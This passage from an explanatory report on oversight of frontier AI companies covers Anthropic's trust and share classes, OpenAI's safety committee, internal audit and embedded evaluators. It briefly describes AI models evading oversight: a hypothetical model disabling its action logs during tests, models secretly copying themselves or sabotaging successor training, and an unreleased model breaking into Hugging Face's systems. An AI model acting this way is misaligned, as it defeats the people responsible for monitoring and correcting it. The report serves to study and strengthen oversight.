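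The membership has changed a lot. The trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, whose knowledge of law and international affairs Anthropic emphasised in its announcement. He was no longer among the trustees in October 2026, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed four:

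- Shah, still the chair and the only one left of the original five.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, who joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

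Stubbs joined only days before Anthropic filed to sell shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, noted that the planned sale was about to put more pressure on the structure. The fifth seat was still vacant in the final prospectus. At least nine people have served in just over three years, and half of the trustees at the time of the listing had served for less than six months. That is a lot of turnover for a body whose main job is to judge directors over the long term.

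### The slow arrival of a majority

Anthropic phased in the trust's power. In 2021, the company's first investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. By 2023 the committee had become the trust, with a right to elect one of five directors, then two, then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The company argued that a young company works best with simple governance, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an untried design.

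The trustees were slow to appoint directors. Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined a year later. By February 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of seven directors. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined around then. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement who had appointed him, and loops had to work out by elimination that it was the trust. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

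Then Kreps resigned in May. The trust still hadn't replaced him by early October, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats. If loops is right about Liddell, people the trust had chosen were a majority of Anthropic's directors for about five weeks between September 2023, when the trust was announced, and October 2026.

The vacancy mattered because the certificate in force before the listing let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied vote of the directors unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a product and the other three had voted to release it, Amodei could have broken the tie in favor of release. He presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would have failed anyway. The empty seat therefore helped management almost as much as an ally on the board would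 have.

### The five classes of stock

In September 2026, Anthropic was asking its shareholders to give the founders collective control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The new structure divides the company's stock into five classes. It took effect with the share sale, which closed on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026).

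| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | Shares 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors | No |
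| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers nearly everything that shareholders decide, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. Class F stock has more votes than all the Class A stock combined, and Anthropic can't dilute its voting power by issuing more shares. An investor who bought a tenth of all Class A shares would have about 5% of the general vote and could not outvote the founders. According to the filing, buyers generally can't affect an outcome "regardless of how they vote".

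Founder control is common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because the founders' special share leaves the election of a majority of the directors to somebody else.

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) names the seven members of the founders' company: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. A majority of them decides how to vote the share, so any four can control it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders. A 60–40 split among Class A shareholders would then become a 60–40 result overall, so ordinary investors would decide the matter.

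Founder control has no fixed end date. Class F disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, control can become more concentrated as founders leave. If only three remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote. The founders also do not need to keep most of their Anthropic stock to retain this power. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and according to Lichtenberg they could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share.

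Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to the Reuters story that KSL carried. Class A shareholders would then control the three general seats, while the trust kept its four. The staggered terms would matter most if the trust had also lost its share of the seats, because a hostile buyer would then need to win at least two consecutive annual elections to take a majority of the seven seats.

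### Who elects each of the seven seats

Before the listing, three groups elected Anthropic's directors. Common stockholders chose two, preferred stockholders chose one, and the trust chose the rest. The listing merged the first two groups' votes into a single general vote that the founders control.

| Director in early October 2026 | Elected before the listing by | Seat now filled by |
| --- | --- | --- |
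| Dario Amodei | Common shareholders | General vote, with a founder majority |
| Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | General vote, with a founder majority |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders | General vote, with a founder majority |
| Reed Hastings | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | The trust (by elimination) | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant | The trust | The trust |

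Anthropic created a board seat in 2023 to give its investors direct representation "into the future", but the founders can now fill it over the objections of every other shareholder. The trust kept its four seats, so Zinner concludes that the listing increased the founders' voting power without replacing the trust's majority.

But filling one of those four seats, as Ortutay reported, requires the consent of a committee the founders are expected to control. So the trust and the founders can each freely choose three directors, and the seventh needs the support of both.

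If the trustees wanted to dismiss the chief executive and the founders wanted to keep him, the trustees could install three directors who agreed with them. They would need the founders' committee to install a fourth, or to remove whoever already held that seat, so the outcome would depend on that director. Someone whom both sides had once accepted might well be a sensible judge, and could side with the trustees. But it is misleading to say the trust can replace a majority of the board on its own.

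The trust also gave the founders a smaller advantage. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating and governance committee, but it exempts companies that another party controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has so much power over its board. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, which the trustees must notify before they appoint a new trustee. The trust is supposed to make the board more independent of management, but in this case it allowed an executive to take a seat she could not otherwise have held.

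### Who can overrule the trust

The rules before the listing are better documented. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes to the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. That route should therefore have closed in February 2026.
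- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Press reports have put the required supermajority at 85%, a figure that appears in neither the lawyers' article nor Anthropic's announcement of the trust.

Yet loops read the certificate of incorporation as Anthropic had amended it in September 2026 and found no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. The post on the earlier certificate had similarly concluded that Anthropic could not take power away from the holder of Class T stock as long as that stock existed, which its author thought "seems crazy".

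The company's lawyers described an override that readers of the certificate couldn't find. The most likely explanation, which loops also suggests, is that it was in the trust agreement, a separate contract that was not public. If so, shareholders using the override would leave the Class T share untouched and rewrite the rules of the trust that holds it. They might change how trustees are chosen, for example, or dissolve the trust. The certificate's protection of the share would do little to prevent that.

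The listing introduced new classes of voting stock. After reading the registration statement, Mowshowitz gave a different account of who can overrule the trust, writing that the founders and employees can do it together. This is plausible given the share classes. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which has no economic value and carries votes only on certain limited matters. Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections. If the trust's powers are among them, employees would give or refuse their agreement through their Class E votes.

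The rule Mowshowitz describes is different from an 85% vote of stockholders. In his account, the founders need the support of their staff, and outside investors have no role. If the threshold were 85% of today's general vote, the founders would supply 50.1 points from Class F and need another 34.9 points from Class A, or about 70% of the Class A votes, so public investors would have a good chance of blocking them. The 85% figure is therefore unconfirmed as a rule for the listed company, and it would be a mistake to treat it and his account as describing the same clause.

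Under either rule, nobody can overrule the trust without the founders, since all other shareholders together have 49.9% of the general vote. Earlier critics worried mostly about investors. In June, Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reported a critique that Anthropic was about to sell "a safety mission Wall Street can veto". The share structure Anthropic adopted that autumn largely addresses this concern. Amazon and Google, which own about 15% and 13% of the company, hold Class N stock and have no general vote.

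The founders, who include the chief executive and the president, are now best placed to overrule the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, they need agreement from people who work for them. In 2023, OpenAI's employees rallied strongly behind their chief executive even though they had no formal vote, and Anthropic's employees would have one. But that vote could also protect the trust, because founders who wanted to abolish it would have to persuade employees, many of whom joined because of the company's safety mission. Whether employees would resist probably depends on how the dispute began and how much their own shares stood to lose.

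### The case for the design

Morley and colleagues argue that the trust lets Anthropic commit itself to safety while still raising money from investors who expect a profit. They say the founders see these aims as connected, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Unlike the people who can replace directors in an ordinary company, the trustees don't gain when the share price rises, so they can support a director who makes an expensive decision for the public's benefit.

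The trust's best feature is that a trustee who votes for caution gives up no money, either personally or for the trust. The OpenAI Foundation's directors, by contrast, oversee a stake worth more than $100 billion, and many of them also sit on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's trustees still have reasons to get along with Anthropic, such as prestige and interesting work, but these are much weaker than a shareholding.

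The designers also included the supermajority override to protect against trustees who turned out badly. The company and certain large, long-standing stockholders can also go to court to enforce the trust's terms. A critic might object that only the company and its owners hold these safeguards, even though the trust is meant to benefit the public. In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer the design as a model for others.

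### The critics

The oldest complaint about the trust is secrecy. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic used the trust to argue that it would put safety ahead of profit, but had not published the trust's details. In October 2026, loops listed two important documents that were still private: the trust agreement and a "Voting Agreement" to which the trust seemed to be a party, and which might have bound it to appoint directors in particular ways. Both may be harmless, but a company that asks the public to rely on a trust should let the public read its terms, and loops urged Anthropic to publish both documents.

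The same forum post argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, since a supermajority of them could apparently change or abolish it. This may have been right as a description of the law, but it doesn't follow that the trust is powerless. Trustees can ordinarily appoint directors without asking stockholders, and an override would require a large group to organise, vote and explain itself. Governments hesitate to abolish independent central banks for similar reasons, even where a simple majority in parliament could do it. The worry is strongest in a crisis over a very valuable model, when the founders and staff would have the most to gain from an override and the least patience with trustees.

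Mowshowitz's objection is about expertise. Anthropic's registration statement describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees at the time of the listing cover the last three well, but none built a career in AI safety, as former trustee Christiano did.

Directors with the right background could make up for this, but the trust's choices so far don't help much. It has appointed the heads of a software company and a drug company, a co-founder of Netflix and a former White House official. Narasimhan, the drug company head, and Liddell, the former official, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026. Narasimhan's background is relevant because a drug company spends years proving that a product is safe before selling it. Still, neither man could independently check a claim about whether a model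 was deceiving its testers.

Anthropic's financial obligations could also limit what the trust's directors are willing to do. Zinner reports that Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion under contracts, mostly for computing, in the twelve months after September 2026, as part of roughly $900 billion in longer commitments. Several of its suppliers are also shareholders. Their Class N stock gives them no general vote, but their contracts set the conditions on which Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner finds no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

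Anthropic's finances may make a short delay easier. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, which is more than it owes for the year, so directors could hold back a model for some months without risking default. A pause of several years could create that risk, because the company would still owe money regardless of who the trustees were.

### What the trustees are known to have done

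Almost all of the public record of the trust's influence concerns appointments. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, and it also credited the trust with earlier choices. Anthropic says the trustees also advise its board and executives on the benefits and risks of AI. The trustees contributed the closing commentary to the company's 2026 Public Benefit Report.

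No public account describes the trustees removing a director, opposing an executive or changing a decision about a model. They may have done some of this privately, and advisers who can replace directors probably get more attention than the advisers at Axon or OpenAI did. But nearly all the information about the trust comes from Anthropic or its lawyers. The only power the trustees have visibly used is the power to appoint directors, and they left it partly unused for months in the year the company went public.

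## What an oversight board is allowed to know

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release and Anthropic's trustees can replace directors, but neither group tests models itself. Both rely largely on reports from the company they oversee. Members can't object to a dangerous result they never hear about, so managers who control the reports can make a veto useless without breaking any rule.

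### From a test result to the overseers

Suppose a tester gives an unreleased model 400 long programming tasks, and in three of them the model switches off the software that records its actions. In a release process like OpenAI's, the result might travel as follows:

1. The tester isn't sure whether the failures are real or a quirk of the test, and spends a week repeating it. Nobody else hears about it in the meantime.
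2. The tester's team summarises dozens of results. "Switched off its logs" becomes "rare oversight-related failures, under 1%".
3. An internal safety group argues about whether the safeguards are good enough, then sends the executives a single recommendation. The argument stays in the room.
4. The executives approve the release and write a paper for the directors, who receive it a few days before they meet. The paper includes a launch date.

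Nobody in this chain has lied, since three failures in 400 is 0.75%, which is under 1%. But if employees gave the model 20,000 such tasks a day, it would switch off its logs about 150 times a day, and no director could work that out from the paper. A company can also avoid bad news by not running a test.

A legal right to information may fix only the last step in getting it to an oversight board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, must receive whatever OpenAI Group's directors regularly receive, but the directors may not be very well informed themselves.

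### What OpenAI's directors were not told

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that on several occasions he had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the board could hardly tell how well those processes worked.

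Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, told the podcast that the company was disappointed to see Toner revisit these issues. He cited the WilmerHale review's finding that product safety was not the cause of the dismissal. In *The Economist*, he and Larry Summers added that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. OpenAI has said that Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund.

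The reply about ChatGPT explains why managers might have thought the launch too minor to mention to the board, but doesn't dispute that they failed to mention it. The launch turned out to be the most important in the company's history. This is a good argument against letting managers decide what is important enough to tell the board, even in good faith.

Toner's claim about safety processes is more serious, and harder to check without the full review. She was also defending a decision that had failed. By her account, the directors' best information came from two executives who went around the chief executive in October 2023 and brought them screenshots and other documents.

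### Facebook's cross-check system

Meta's Oversight Board had its own staff, money in a trust and the right to question the company, but it still lacked important information when it was asked to rule on Donald Trump's suspension in January 2021. Facebook, as the company was then known, ran a system called cross-check, which gave posts by prominent users extra review before moderators could remove them. Facebook did not mention the system when it referred the case, and did so only after the board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process. Facebook later told the board that it used cross-check for a "small number" of decisions.

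In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that cross-check covered about 5.8 million users, citing documents copied by former employee Frances Haugen. The next month, the board concluded in a report that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". Facebook told the board that the number seemed small to teams handling millions of decisions a day, but conceded that its wording could mislead and promised to be clearer in future.

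The same report shows that Facebook usually answered the board's questions. Of the 156 the board had asked about its published decisions, the company answered 130 in full and 12 in part, and declined 14. This is a respectable record, but the board could not ask about documents it didn't know existed.

The board did much better once it had seen more of the documents. In December 2022 it found that cross-check served Meta's business interests more directly than its human rights commitments, and that posts by users on the lists stayed up for more than five days on average while reviewers decided whether to remove them. The board had been able to judge the system all along, but it lacked the information to do so until an employee and a newspaper exposed how the system worked.

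### Internal audit and the board's own staff

Large companies have long used internal audit teams to check what managers tell directors. These teams are made up of employees who test whether the company's controls work. The team's head usually reports to the chief executive on routine administration, but a committee of directors approves the team's plan and budget, hears its findings without executives present, and decides whether to dismiss its head. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have such a team. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, proposed a similar rule in 2013 and withdrew it.

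In the example of the 400 tasks, an auditor could compare the original test records with the summary that went to the directors, and notice that it no longer mentioned the logs. The auditor could also check whether and when the company had run every test its safety policy requires. Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the guide to ethics boards, argued in a separate 2023 paper that AI developers need internal audit because it would give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. He acknowledged that people with the right skills are scarce. Auditors also tend to check whether a company followed its process, and may not notice that the process is bad.

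Audit findings may not reach the outside body that oversees the company. An audit team at Anthropic would normally report to the company's directors, so the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust would hear about a problem only if a director told them. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, while an audit team would probably report to the board of OpenAI Group. Either company could fix this by requiring that the outside body receive every audit report at the same time as the directors.

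An oversight board can also hire its own people, as DeepMind Health's reviewers did for their security tests. Permanent staff could do more, such as reading test records for weeks before a meeting, drafting questions and having someone repeat a suspicious test. But Meta's board had staff when it missed cross-check. Its staff would have needed permission to search the company's records themselves, without first naming the document they wanted.

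### Protected channels for employees

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Computer Weekly quoted their view that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' risks that the public doesn't, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" won't do enough to change the companies' incentives. The Hill reported that they also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to act.

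OpenAI had just dropped exit terms under which departing employees could lose their equity for criticising the company. The signatories wanted every company to give up such terms and to set up an anonymous channel to its directors, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

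California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives directors some access to internal warnings. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for reports of catastrophic danger and give each person who makes a report monthly updates on it. They must also share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that anyone accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. These rules would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, who had to rely on executives approaching them personally.

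The law has gaps, though. Only employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks have a right to use the channel, so a salesperson or an engineer on another team who notices a problem does not. The law also doesn't require anyone to send the reports to Anthropic's trustees, because they are neither officers nor directors. Quarterly reports may also arrive too late, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only weeks after concluding that it might reach the Critical threshold.

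### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators can give overseers a report that management didn't write, if they have enough access to write one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get limited time, information and access to the model. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", so both leave companies to decide what is appropriate.

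In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations with a checklist that evaluators fill in. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1 the company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose its conflicts of interest. On the checklist, evaluators state, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

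*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the conflict rules have many gaps. The employment question covers only current employment, so it misses a consultant who finished last month and a tester with a job offer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about interests from the previous four years. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic before its share sale. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No" on the checklist. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have been more open than the standard required, but the standard should have required that disclosure.

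His other objection is that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and AEF-1 can't remove that reason as long as the company decides whom to invite. Bak-Coleman also complained in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), that many of the forum's members share donors and people, and that some of those people used to work at AI companies. The overlap is harmful even though it exists partly because few people outside that world can do this work.

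In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum went further with an open letter about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company and can see its systems and talk to its staff. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 200 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It states that no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it. It also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for each company to host several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

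### What companies have agreed to

In the week before the letter, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access", and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September. The letter cites supportive posts by the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, though posts commit companies to much less than contracts do. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Musk also proposed that companies test each other's models. That would conflict with the letter's rule on ownership. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

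In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week project in unusual detail. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports Apollo's rules for talking to staff.

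| | What the letter asks for | What OpenAI agreed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The same systems, data and spaces as senior staff who do comparable work | Transluce: selected models, test records and internal evaluations; OpenAI decides on each further request |
| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Apollo: pre-approved employees; with anyone else, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
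| Publication | Evaluators control the text; short-lived redactions, for listed reasons only | Transluce: controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information |
| Payment | Nothing that depends on the findings | Transluce: no fee; OpenAI pays for computing and provides workspace |
| Directors | Prompt and unfiltered contact | Transluce: can take concerns to the SSC, which receives the full report |

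The last of these terms is the most valuable for oversight. The SSC will receive an account of OpenAI's alignment tests that management has neither written nor shortened. Kolter and his colleagues could use it to check what management has told them. OpenAI's directors had few ways to make such checks in 2023.

The access is much weaker than Altman promised. Transluce wrote that it is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees. The industry has not agreed on a standard, but the forum had published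 its letter two months earlier.

Apollo accepted another restriction, on publishing what it learns in conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Apollo can't publish such information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had skipped a test, for example, Apollo would need either a record of the omission or OpenAI's confirmation to publish it. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Careful readers will learn something from a refusal, but not what the engineer said.

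By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about the assessment's scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the contract, and they know about it only because Apollo had negotiated the right to describe the assessment's limits in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal.

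Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compared its role to contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an oversight board shouldn't treat it as an independent source.

Anthropic said it would set up an embedded programme too. METR's November assessment, which found that AI was significantly speeding up the company's model development, shows that Anthropic will accept uncomfortable findings. The early adopters of AEF-1 that the letter cites, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, are all evaluators. An AI company can host an evaluator that follows the standard without adopting any of it itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*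 (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

### Confidentiality and security

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any safeguards. Test results can include instructions for making a pathogen, and chat records contain customers' private data. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so an evaluator who learns that the company will delay its next model could profit by trading them. Each additional person with access is someone else a spy could bribe or hack. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential, and concludes that experts should examine them under secure conditions instead of relying on publication.

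GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedding evaluators in a company allows deeper access under stronger security controls. Transluce's staff, for instance, will work on site with OpenAI's devices, so OpenAI doesn't have to send its models anywhere. Security is a good reason to vet the evaluators and watch what they copy, but not to show them less than a comparable employee sees.

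Keeping secrets from the public is also easier to justify than keeping them from an oversight board. A recipe for a pathogen shouldn't appear in a public report, but SSC members are already legally required to keep secrets, and they can't judge the safeguards without knowing what the model can do. The letter's signatories would let a company redact intellectual property, customers' information, private details and anything that endangers security or public safety. OpenAI's right to request redactions of "other non-public information" is much broader, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

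Slack is a harder case because employees use it for medical leave, legal advice and gossip as well as for work, and they might write less honestly if outsiders could read every channel. OpenAI could open the channels where staff discuss training and safety tests and keep the rest closed. Staff would be a little less candid in the open channels, but evaluators could find problems that nobody had thought to tell them about.

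### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the worst risks may arise long before release, for example if a model secretly runs copies of itself on the company's computers or sabotages the training of its successor. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased, so a veto over releases would not have prevented the break-in.

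The existing bodies' authority over internal use varies widely. The SSC's powers probably cover the company's internal use of a dangerous model, though the contract that defines its right of approval isn't public. Internal use is also harder to oversee in practice, because it can start on any day and spread from team to team without the review deadline that a launch gives the committee.

Anthropic's trustees elect directors who have authority over everything the company does, including its internal use of a model, whether or not the model has launched. Before the listing, the trust was entitled to advance notice of transfers of a capable model, but no published rule requires notice when Anthropic's own staff start using one. Meta's Oversight Board and OpenAI's well-being council have no say over internal use.

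California officials may hear about developers' internal use of their AI models before some of these overseers do. The state's frontier AI law requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the developers write the assessments themselves.

GovAI recommends continuous outside assessment of internal use, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. It wants evaluators to check how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's pilot covers some of this, since Apollo is supposed to examine internal use and Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. But under its agreement, Transluce can't publish results about such models. If OpenAI kept its strongest models internal, the SSC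 could read Transluce's findings about them, but the public could read only about weaker models.

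## Amendment, enforcement and funding: what keeps a board in place

A company can strip even a well-informed oversight board of its power without openly breaking a promise. It can rewrite the board's rules, disregard them when nobody has the right to sue, or stop paying. The former independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, accuse its owners of doing all three. Their dispute tests how well a contract can protect overseers from a determined owner.

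### Changing the rules

Companies usually protect a board's rules by requiring a supermajority to change them. How much that helps depends on who holds the votes. At Anthropic, no supermajority can form without the founders' votes, so the requirement protects the trust much better from investors than from the founders.

Requiring outside consent protects a board better than requiring a shareholder vote, because a company can't get outside consent by issuing shares to friendly investors. Meta needs its Oversight Board's agreement to amend the charter, and OpenAI needs the California attorney general's agreement to end their memorandum. Board members who can veto changes to their own rules will protect the board, but they may also use the veto to protect their own positions. An attorney general has no seat on the board to defend, but the next one elected may care less about the memorandum.

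A company can often get around both protections by changing a related rule. If a charter permanently guarantees seven independent members but lets the company define independence and set the quorum, the company could disqualify the members it dislikes, lower the quorum and hold valid meetings without them. The amendment clause should therefore also cover eligibility, quorum, terms and budget, and bind any new owner.

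### Who can go to court

A court will hear a claim only from someone with standing, a legally recognised right to bring it. Who has standing depends mostly on the legal form of the promise.

| Form of the promise | Who can usually enforce it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A PBC's duty to balance interests | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million of them in a listed company if that is less | The public can't sue, and the legal test is lenient |
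| A contract | The parties, and any outsiders it names | Overseers are often neither |
| A purpose trust | An enforcer whom the trust document names or a court appoints | The company may have chosen the enforcer |
| A charity's purpose | The state attorney general, the charity's own directors and a few others | Attorneys general have many charities and few staff |

A PBC's shareholders can pool their holdings to reach the threshold for suing. At the $83 that investors paid in Anthropic's share sale, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so a well-funded advocacy group could buy enough to sue, though most people with that much money in a company would rather sue over the share price.

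A 2026 Delaware case shows the usual pattern. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) describes a deal in which investment funds agreed to lend about $28 million to MPower, a student lender and public benefit corporation. The funds gained the right to appoint most of the board and to convert their debt into shares, which would cut the other stockholders' ownership from 74.5% to 15%. Stockholders did not vote on the deal, and current and former stockholders sued the directors who approved it.

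Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must normally seek the best price. According to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026), the MPower ruling was the first to address how that duty fits with a PBC's balancing duty, and the court held that the duty to seek the best price did not apply to PBC directors. This gives directors more room to turn down a rich buyer who would abandon the company's purpose. It also removes one of the few claims that stockholders could use to hold directors to account, without giving the public a claim.

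Purpose trusts have no beneficiaries who could sue neglectful trustees. At Anthropic, the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the terms of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would probably sue trustees who were too aggressive but have little reason to sue trustees who did nothing. Anthropic could correct this by also naming an enforcer with no stake in the company, such as a charity or a retired judge, and giving that enforcer access to the trust's records and money for lawyers.

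Charities have the strongest public enforcer. A state attorney general can demand a charity's records, ask a court to block a sale of its assets, recover money its directors misused, and seek to remove those directors. In California, a charity's directors and officers can also sue, as can people with a contractual or property interest in its assets and private persons authorised by the attorney general. Donors usually give up control of a gift once they make it, unless they attached conditions.

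### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

The verdict in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI left open whether a donor can enforce an AI charity's purpose. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million when it was a nonprofit, and in 2024 he sued it for, in effect, stealing a charity. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put his claims outside the three-year limit.

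The jury was only advisory, but Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The case provides almost no guidance on standing. The jurors stopped at the first question on their form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* adds that the verdict left open whether donors to nonprofit AI laboratories can challenge the laboratories' conversion into businesses. The case does not prove that donors can't sue, or that OpenAI honored its charitable purpose.

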